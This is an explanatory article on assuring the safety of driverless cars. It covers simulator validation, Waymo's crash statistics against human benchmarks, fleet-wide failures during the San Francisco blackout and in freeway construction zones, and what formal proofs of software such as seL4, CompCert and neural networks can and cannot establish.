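| Camera, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

The simulated car moved differently from the real one, travelling 30% further at the same throttle setting. But sensing seems to have mattered more. When the researchers gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs on the harder course, both in simulation and in reality. The failures had not appeared in simulation because the simulated sensor data were too clean.

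These are small numbers from a toy-sized car, so the failure rates mean little for road vehicles. But they show that similar totals can hide disagreement between simulation and the real world. Across the four rows, the real car failed in 7 of 19 runs and the simulated one in 5 of 19, but they never both failed in the same row.

Simulation can also miss problems outside driving. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for capturing space debris that appeared to meet its requirements in simulation, but tests on physical hardware revealed limitations.

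### What would validate a simulator?

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with a direct comparison of failure rates. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want to be 95% confident that the two rates agree to within two percentage points, but after allowing for chance variation they are only 83% confident. Running 4,000 simulations raises this to 91%. They then improve the simulator, which produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%), and their confidence just passes 95%.

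The accepted simulator produced near misses in 2.83% of 50,000 scenarios, plus or minus about 0.15 percentage points. That margin applies only to the rate in the simulator. The comparison with road driving allowed the simulated and real rates to differ by two percentage points, so the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8% to 4.8%. Another million simulated runs would not narrow that range.

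Simulated and real results also have to be compared case by case, because agreement on a rate is not enough, as the model car shows. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that the comparison has to fit the claim it is meant to support. To support a claim that a car's planning software handles cut-ins, engineers could run the same software version through the same cut-ins on a track and in simulation, and check that it brakes at the same moments and leaves similar gaps. Those cases should have played no part in tuning the simulator. A claim about the whole car also needs evidence that, with simulated sensors, it misses the same objects as the real car does in the same glare or rain. A claim about its crash rate needs evidence on how often each dangerous situation arises and how other drivers respond.

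Some of the comparison cases must be real failures, because a simulator that never produces a failure will agree perfectly with a record of successes. Missing a danger should also count for more than raising a false alarm, which mostly wastes engineers' time.

Crashes, unlike near misses, are too rare for this. At three crashes per million miles, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain none, even if the car is several times worse than a human driver.

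Testers can get more out of limited road data by also simulating each recorded event. *Sim2Val* (2025) describes replaying two seconds of a real log and letting the simulator continue for eight. Testers then use the differences between the paired real and simulated results to correct the results of a much larger set of simulations. If the squared correlation between real and simulated results is 0.5, even unlimited simulation only halves the variance of the estimate, as doubling the road data would. That is a modest gain compared with a 1,000-fold speed-up, but it includes a correction for the simulator's errors.

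For rarer events, Zhao and colleagues propose combining such comparisons with evidence about the simulator's physical models and the quality of its development, but they leave the method to future work. They would also keep comparing the simulator with the road after the cars enter service, and withdraw the simulator's approval if the two diverge.

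## What has the record of driverless cars shown, and what did it miss?

Driverless cars in public service now provide data on real crashes, which a simulator cannot. The largest published record comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But between December 2025 and July 2026, Waymo's cars also caused traffic jams in San Francisco twice and drove into closed freeway lanes, and hardly any of this affects the crash rates.

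### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The totals in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
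| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Injury, between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. A fleet that has had three could plausibly average from about 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes over that distance, and even 8.8 would be about 85% below the human figure. The count may rise a little, because Waymo does not include a crash in this category until it has obtained the police report.

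Waymo calculates the human crash rates from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven. It counts only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also adjusts the injury crash rate for crashes that nobody reported to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that these make up 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

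That is a large correction, and Waymo accepts that the true share may differ between cities. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments include no correction.

The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. It sorted the crashes into 11 types and found none that was significantly more common than among human drivers. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% rarer, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. The reduction is still 96% now that the fleet has driven nearly five times as far.

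### A second count by an insurers' institute

Waymo accounts for crashes that human drivers don't report by adding them to the human total. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, instead removed from Waymo's total the crashes that a human driver would not have reported (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Until 2025, federal rules made companies report almost any contact. The researchers read the companies' accounts of incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found that a reasonable person would or might have done so in 22% of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars.

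Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. This figure depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which incidents to count. Counting all 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars would give a rate of 7.4, nearly twice the human one, although that would compare incidents as minor as scratches with crashes that people reported to the police. Counting injury crashes requires less judgement, and Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81% in those, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The two results are not fully independent, since both use Waymo's own mileage and the crash reports that companies file.

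The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was about 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

In San Francisco, the estimated reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. Teoh and colleagues used drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, who had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, more than five times as high, partly because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive. The reduction is 76% by Teoh and colleagues' figures and 90% by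 Waymo's. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in both comparisons, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a car "safe". Other benchmarks are harder to build. Waymo says no public data are good enough to compare its cars with taxi drivers across a wide range of crashes. When a New York report claimed that Waymo's cars had more serious crashes per mile than the city's for-hire fleet, Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, said the claim was wrong. Insurance claims allow a comparison with newer cars. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

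### Empty cars and patchy data

Some of the fall in injuries is unrelated to good driving, because robotaxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect across all companies that file federal reports. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Among occupied driverless cars, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

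Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments are down by 82% too. This is a good reply because it shows that severe crashes are rarer, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in injuries comes from empty seats.

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. In the institute's data, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 13 two-vehicle crashes, and the Waymo hit the vehicle in front in two. Waymo's cars got hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars, although the data are just compatible with no difference. A car that brakes too readily, as Autoware did in simulation, might instead get hit more often than a human-driven car.

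The institute was less satisfied with the data. Its president, David Harkey, said in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 50 crashes that met or might have met the institute's criteria, but nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate without its mileage. Duplicate reports and redacted accounts also make the files slow to use, and Teoh and colleagues think that reading every account by hand will soon be impractical.

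The companies also write the accounts themselves. Jang had a language model read them and compared its answers with the coded parts of the reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The model's answer, based on the company's account, matched in only seven of them.

### Why the death rate is still unknown

Waymo's total mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's target of 275 million miles for the death rate, but that target assumes that a single version of the software drove all the miles, without a death, on the same mix of roads that the claim covers.

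People have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025 a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo was not to blame, but human crash rates also include crashes in which the driver was blameless, so a fair comparison has to count the death. With one death counted, the required distance is about 435 million miles.

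The earlier record of no fatal crashes also proves little. Teoh and colleagues found none in the first 50 million miles, but human drivers would have been in only about 1.1 over that distance on the same kinds of road. Driverless cars with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths, and it counts them together with serious injuries.

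The software has changed as well. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It gave the total as 170.7 million at the end of 2025, so more than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. Pooling gives a precise average for past versions but is weaker evidence about the current one, which may be worse. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* concerns cars that failed to wait for school buses. On September 22, 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The recall covers only software released from August 20 until the release of November 5, which suggests that an update introduced the fault.

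Finally, the comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles to analyse, and none of its five areas gets much snow. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon who has long studied self-driving car safety, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that most of the miles come from places with fairly good driving conditions.

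Koopman thinks Waymo will need to drive a billion miles before anyone knows how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. The arithmetic roughly supports his estimate. At the 2024 national rate, human drivers would cause about 12 deaths over that distance. A fleet twice as safe would average six, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have six or fewer only about 5% of the time. If a fleet were much safer, the difference could become clear after fewer miles.

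Waymo also points to simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulations include only crashes that human drivers had, so they can't include the kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

### Failures outside the crash rates

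On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many asked at once that the requests piled up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Some stopped in the middle of intersections. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported, and at least one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

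Waymo promised to give its cars better information about power cuts, but the next big jam had a different cause. On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks, and Waymo's cars blocked junctions as the crowd tried to leave. Some people were stuck behind them for over three hours, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026). Several cars ran out of battery in the traffic. At least two drove over exploding fireworks, and one of those cars caught fire.

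Four days later NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. Cars had driven straight into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The letter named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) described Waymo as the clear target. NHTSA said that emergency scenes are an ordinary part of driving, not rare "edge cases".

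Waymo's cars also had problems on freeways. In the Phoenix area, they drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19. Waymo cut back its freeway service while engineers worked on the fault (Quartz, 2026), but on May 18 seven cars in the Bay Area drove past cones into lanes with active construction. Three days later Waymo suspended all freeway trips in the United States. It also paused its Atlanta service because of flooding. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

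Even a perfect crash database would have shown little of this. Waymo's comparison includes a crash only if something touched the Waymo, which matches how police records count vehicles. A car that holds up an ambulance for ten minutes therefore adds nothing to the crash rate, even if the patient dies. The comparison also covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeway incidents. And a single bad day barely changes the average. In the first half of 2026 the fleet drove about 556,000 miles a day, so one day is about 0.2% of the record. At its usual rate, the fleet has an injury crash about once every three days, and even a tenfold increase for one day would add only three or four to a total of 183.

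### Why a whole fleet can fail at once

Human drivers make mistakes too, but mostly different ones at different times. If one driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly, whereas seven cars with the same software are likely to misread it in the same way. Identical backup systems have the same weakness, but they are held as spares, while these cars are all on the road at once.

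Shared services add to the problem. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each of which requests remote help about once every ten hours, and the staff can answer 300 requests an hour. On a normal day, the staff can easily handle the 100 or so requests that arrive each hour. But if the traffic lights fail and all 1,000 cars request help within half an hour, the staff can answer only 150 of them in that time. The other 850 cars are left waiting, the last of them for nearly three hours. The fleet blocks the city even though each car is operating cautiously, as its designers intended.

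Bryant Walker Smith observed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis blocked others during the December blackout, so staff may have had to free particular cars first. He suspects that companies manage each car separately when they need to manage the fleet as a system. Sam Gebler, who leads the city's firefighters' union, said in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) that when the first car in a line can't handle a situation, the cars behind it stop too.

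More ordinary miles provide almost no evidence about failures like these, because the risk has to be measured per city-wide emergency rather than per mile. Waymo's 271.3 million miles included some smaller power cuts, which Waymo says its cars handled well, and one that darkened a third of a major city. By the 3/p rule, a fleet would have to get through about 30 such emergencies in a row without a jam to show with 95% confidence that it would jam in fewer than one in ten. The fleet is also growing, and success with a few hundred cars is little evidence of how a few thousand would perform.

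Expert review anticipated this problem better than operating experience did. Before the blackout, Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency plans that covered lost communications, overwhelmed remote workers and roads blocked by automated vehicles. In late 2024 a federal advisory committee had also recommended planning for emergencies. Neither recommendation required crash data. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, now wants companies to prove before deployment that they are ready for large crowds and changing traffic during major events.

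### How much should the failures count?

Critics argue that the public is taking part in an experiment with an unknown death rate. Bruce Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes the objection that a drug company could not excuse a death in a cancer trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. He finds both this objection and the statistical case for the cars compelling. Koopman argues more narrowly that a company should not claim its cars are safer than human drivers until it has the data on deaths.

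Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, replied in GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by one incident or viral video. He is right about injuries. Waymo's cars had about 841 fewer injury crashes than its benchmark predicts, and the benchmark's human crash rate would have to be more than five times too high to erase that advantage. No review, coverage figure or simulation could have supported such a claim before release. The traffic jams and blocked ambulances would have to cause hundreds of injuries to offset the reduction. Nothing reported so far comes close, although federal crash reports do not record how long an ambulance had to wait.

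Adkins's argument applies less well to the incidents of 2025 and 2026, because many of them were not isolated. Thirteen cars failed in much the same way in freeway construction zones in under six weeks, and a power cut stopped cars across a city. Engineers should treat such clusters as evidence of a design fault, whatever the average crash rate.

The crash record also comes too late to show whether the next version should go on the road. Waymo says it approves each release on evidence gathered beforehand and uses the crash data afterwards to check that its approval process works. The school-bus fault got through that process when the fleet's overall crash record was already excellent.

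## What does a formal proof establish, and when is it out of reach?

Unlike a crash record, a formal proof can be completed before release, and it covers every behaviour of a model of the software, including on inputs that nobody thought to test. Engineers have proved the core of an operating system and most of a compiler correct, and these proofs have held up well, although critics in the 1970s and 1980s had argued that proofs of real programs would be worthless, impossible or both. Engineers have had much less success proving perception software correct, mainly because nobody can state precisely what a perception network should do.

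### One braking rule, three kinds of proof

Suppose the property to be proved is "the software issues the brake command whenever the measured distance is below 20 metres". Suppose also that the distance sensor sometimes picks up a false echo, so the programmer makes the car brake only after two readings in a row below 20 metres.

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach. Here a state consists of the current reading (a whole number from 0 to 100), whether the previous reading was short, and whether the brake is on, which gives at most 101 × 2 × 2 = 404 states. The model checker starts at the initial state, tries every possible next reading, and does the same from each new state until it finds no more. It checks the property in each state it reaches and soon finds a counterexample: after a reading of 50 and then one of 15, the brake is still off.

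The engineer now has to decide whether the program or the specification is wrong. If she thinks one short reading should not trigger the brakes, she can change the property to "whenever two successive readings are below d", and the model checker will confirm that it holds in every reachable state. This doesn't show whether waiting for the second reading is safe.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies model checking to a similar controller, for a robot that inspects nuclear stores. The robot slows down when radiation exceeds one threshold and stops when it exceeds a higher one. Model checking becomes difficult as models grow. Ten distance sensors like the one above have about 10²⁰ combinations of readings, so engineers usually have to simplify the model or use tools that handle many states at once.

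Theorem proving uses logical argument instead of enumeration, so it can cover every value of d and any length of operation. Suppose the program keeps a flag that records whether the previous reading was below d. In each cycle it does two things:

1. It turns the brake on if the new reading is below d and the flag is true.
2. It sets the flag to true if the new reading is below d, and to false otherwise.

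The proof needs an invariant, a statement that stays true however long the program runs. Here the invariant is that, at the start of each cycle, the flag is true exactly when the previous reading was below d. It holds at the start of the first cycle because there is no previous reading and the flag is false, and step 2 restores it in every cycle. So if two successive readings are below d, the flag is true when the second one arrives, and step 1 turns the brake on. Traditionally, a person finds the invariants and guides the argument, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step of the argument.

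Now suppose a small neural network decides when to brake. It takes the measured distance x, calculates a score, and brakes if the score is positive. It has two neurons, each of which replaces negative values with zero:

h₁ = max(0, 30 − x), h₂ = max(0, 10 − x), score = h₁ − h₂ − 5

A verifier has to show that the score is positive for every x from 0 to 20. A quick way is to bound each neuron separately. Over this range h₁ lies between 10 and 30 and h₂ between 0 and 10, so the score is at least 10 − 10 − 5 = −5. This bound is too low to prove the property because it combines the lowest h₁, which occurs at 20 metres, with the highest h₂, which occurs at 0. The verifier then splits the range at 10 metres, where h₂ reaches zero and stays there. Up to 10 metres the score is always 15, and from 10 to 20 metres it is 25 − x, which is at least 5. The property therefore holds for every distance in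 the range, including fractions of a metre.

Each neuron that can switch within the range may double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), so practical verifiers need bounds tight enough to rule out nearly all of them.

### Measured distance and actual distance

All three proofs are about the measured distance. If mud on the sensor makes a car 10 metres ahead appear to be 100 metres away, the software can satisfy the property and still drive into that car. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the description may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini considered this the more fundamental of two problems with proofs. Every model has this weakness, because a model is useful only if it leaves out most of the detail. Ladkin discusses this point in connection with the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith.

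The proof itself may also be wrong, through a human slip or a fault in the proof tool. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce this risk greatly. They also noted that an assessor who found an error in a proof would still know nothing about the software's failure rate, which might be very high or very low.

These doubts matter a great deal when the target failure rate is very low. Suppose software will never fail dangerously if its proof and all the assumptions behind it are sound, but will fail once in 100,000 hours if they are not. To claim an average of one failure in a billion hours, an assessor would have to be 99.99% sure that they are all sound. The assessor can't get that figure from the proof, because the proof depends on those assumptions.

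In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, John McCarthy (1989) distinguished a program's specification from its real-world purpose, as the National Research Council committee later did. He used the example of a program that directs landings at an airport. Mathematics alone can settle whether the program waits for one aircraft to leave the runway before clearing the next to land, but safe landings also depend on the sensors, the radios, the pilots' obedience and the absence of aircraft not using the system. A proof can cover these factors only if it includes a theory of how pilots and aircraft behave, and its conclusion is then only as reliable as that theory.

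### Can anyone prove a program correct?

Some computer scientists thought formal verification of programs was misguided. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, retold it, simplified it and used it elsewhere, not because of a long chain of formal logic. In one of their examples, an American and a Japanese team proved contradictory results about the same topological object. The teams exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake. The Japanese team gave way only after a third group produced another proof that agreed with the Americans.

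They argued that proofs of programs could never go through this process, because nobody would read them. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier, gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED", and has to take the result on faith.

McCarthy replied that researchers had expected from the start that such proofs would be too long and dull for people to check, and had meant computers to check them. This seems right, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a proof checker can be a fairly small program that many people examine and use. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accepted that proof and programming are both social activities but saw no conflict with formal verification. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, reports that when the computer scientist Harry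 Lewis chose the 1979 paper for a collection of classics, one of Lewis's colleagues complained of its "polemical overreach".

Other parts of the paper have lasted better. Requirements start out informal, so a person has to formalize them, and no proof can check that step. Real specifications can also be enormous. The French national railway's payroll had more than 3,000 pay rates. Real programs keep changing, and changing a single line may invalidate a proof. De Millo and colleagues also worried about overconfidence. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified software, had made no special provision for handling errors because they did not expect verified programs to have any.

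In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a reader with ten years' experience of statistical software agreed with the paper and could not recall a single case in which a proof would have been useful. The reader also distinguished mistakes in writing a program, the only kind a proof can rule out, from mistakes in its specification.

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". He reasoned that a proof about an algorithm can be conclusive because an algorithm is an abstract object. But a running program is a physical process inside a machine, and people can learn how physical things behave only from experience.

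In *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis et al., 1989), ten researchers, including Victor Basili and Nancy Leveson, called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They objected that nobody in the field promised absolute guarantees about programs running on hardware. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had done so. Hoare had written that pure deduction from a program's text could, in principle, reveal every consequence of running it. Fetzer did not object to proofs whose conclusions depend on stated assumptions about the machine.

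The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. The logician Jon Barwise pointed out that the gap Fetzer described separates all applied mathematics from the world. Engineers trust calculations about a bridge only as far as they have evidence that the equations fit real bridges. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), Barwise thought that models of computers were better than most, because people build the machines and know how they work. That is a good defence of a proof about code running on a processor, but a much weaker one of a proof that relies on a model of traffic, because nobody designed traffic.

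In *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) offered a short refutation of the claim that programs cannot be verified. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is a statement that is always true, one step of logic proves that any program meets it, so verification is clearly possible. The example also shows that a proof establishes nothing about how a program behaves if the specification requires nothing.

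### How verified software has fared

In 1979 De Millo and colleagues could say that nobody had verified a working system. Thirty years later, a team in Australia finished a proof for seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's memory and keeps other programs from interfering with each other. The proof showed that about 7,500 lines of C code meet a formal specification of what the kernel should do. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the proof, puts its length at 200,000 lines. That is about 27 lines of proof for each line of code, compared with 67 in De Millo and colleagues' imaginary example.

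*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that verification found 144 defects in the kernel's C code, in addition to 16 that student projects and early work on a version for another processor had found before verification began in earnest. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the detailed design. In one place, for example, the code checked for the wrong value when testing whether an interrupt was waiting. The comparison with testing is not entirely fair, because nobody had tried to test the kernel as thoroughly as an aircraft manufacturer would. At an earlier stage, the team had compared the detailed design with the specification and made about 500 changes as a result, roughly half of which concerned bugs.

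The proof took far more work than the kernel did:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Building general proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving that the code meets them | 11 |

Klein and colleagues estimated that a team using the same methods could build and verify a similar kernel in about eight person-years, only twice the estimated effort of building one conventionally with no proof.

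Some changes to seL4 took far more work to re-verify than others. Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to re-verify. But one change to the way programs reply to each other's messages, which affected less than 5% of the code, took about a person-year because it broke invariants used throughout the proof. De Millo and colleagues were right that a small change can undo a great deal of proof, although most changes to seL4 did not.

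Klein (2009) states that the original seL4 proof assumes the correctness of the compiler, the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware. Later work, which took about two person-years, extended the proof to the machine code, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof still leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The formal models also don't represent time, so a proof that one program cannot read another's secrets doesn't rule out leaks through how long an operation takes.

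CompCert, a verified C compiler, allows a more direct comparison with unverified software. Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah generated random C programs, translated each with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. By 2011 they had reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in compilers, including the widely used GCC and LLVM. They also found some in CompCert, but these were in parts the proof did not cover, such as the code that first reads and simplifies a program. After CompCert's developers fixed those bugs, the team used about six years of processor time on further tests and found no other case in which it generated wrong code. Random testing can't rule out such cases, but the team kept finding them in every other compiler it tested.

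The most systematic search for faults in verified software concerned distributed systems, in which several computers keep shared records consistent even when messages go missing or machines crash. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months examining three of them. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
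|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It did not forbid carrying out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make a tool accept an incorrect program |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |

They looked for mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. The faults in the connecting code came from mistaken assumptions. One system assumed that the network never loses or repeats messages, but sent them by a method that allows both. A single lost message could permanently hide an update from the users of one server.

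The components at fault typically had only a few hundred lines of code, so testers knew where to concentrate. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for these components that can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. All three systems were research prototypes, and a commercial team might have caught the simpler mistakes. Still, as with CompCert, the verified code behaved as proved, and the bugs came from assumptions the proof relied on.

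Many projects verify only a model of their design and then write the code by hand. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) reports that gaps between such models and the code are common. In ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates large computer systems, one indivisible step in the protocol becomes several simultaneous operations in the code. Model checking the protocol alone cannot find bugs that depend on the order of those operations. The braking program could have the same problem if a programmer made it faster by running its two steps in parallel. The flag might then change before the brake check had read it, and the proof would no longer apply. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells testing tools, describes similar problems in software based on Raft, a protocol with a formal specification.

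### What verifiers prove about neural networks

The easiest networks to verify take a few measured numbers as input. The standard example is an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. They use the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft to advise the drone to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or not to turn.

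In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University proved several properties of these networks. For example, if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the networks they checked never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice. They also found inputs for which a network broke a property it should have had. Engineers can define such properties exactly, since distance and speed are already numbers, as in the braking rule. But the proofs cover only the advice, and whether the drone avoids a collision also depends on how both aircraft move afterwards.

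Researchers have begun to verify more of the loop from sensing to movement. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables. Its developers verified both the networks that interpret its sonar images and some aspects of the whole vehicle's behaviour, and used simulation to check their models.

A camera image does not record the distance to a pedestrian as a number, so for image networks verifiers usually prove a narrower property called local robustness. They prove that no small change to the pixels of one correctly classified image will change the network's answer. Suppose a tiny colour picture has 3,072 brightness values, each from 0 to 255, and the proof allows each to change by up to 2. The proof covers up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, different images, far too many to test individually. But if the pedestrian takes one step to the left,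 many pixels change by much more than 2, and the proof does not cover the new image.

The networks in these proofs have become much larger. By 2023, the benchmarks in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, ranged from the ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Size alone is a poor guide to what a tool can prove, because more neurons can switch between active and inactive as the permitted change to the input grows. A tool that succeeds on a huge network with tiny input changes may fail on a small one with larger changes.

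The gap between model and reality that Littlewood and Strigini describe also appears inside the computer. Many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but hardware rounds numbers. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used these rounding errors to construct misclassified images where a verifier had guaranteed that none existed.

### Why nobody can specify "recognises every pedestrian"

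A network that reports a pedestrian in every image literally satisfies the specification "recognises every pedestrian", and a verifier could prove this in moments, but a car using that network would never move. A useful specification must also forbid false alarms, so it has to define exactly which images show a pedestrian.

If engineers could write a rule that decides whether any image shows a real person, including images of someone crouching beside a van or a figure on a poster, they could run that rule as a program. It would already be the perfect detector they wanted the network to be.

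Engineers could instead define pedestrian images as those that a graphics program can draw from three-dimensional models of people. That definition is precise enough for a proof, at least in principle. But the proof would cover only the bodies, clothes, postures and lighting that the program can produce. Engineers would then have to show that these cover everyone the car might meet, which is the same difficulty as validating a simulator.

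Some images also have no single right answer. At night, a bag of rubbish and a person lying under a dark coat might look identical to the camera. A network that sees only that image must give the same answer in both cases, so no network can meet a specification that forbids both missing a person and raising a false alarm.

A realistic requirement therefore has to tolerate some errors, for instance by limiting how often the car misses a pedestrian in the conditions it will meet. Whether a network satisfies this requirement depends on how often each kind of scene occurs on real roads, which engineers have to estimate from data. They can still prove conditional statements, such as that the car will stop in time if the detector reports every pedestrian within a certain distance, but they need statistical evidence that the condition holds. Alternatively, they can limit the proof to a small monitor.

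### Cheaper proofs, same specifications

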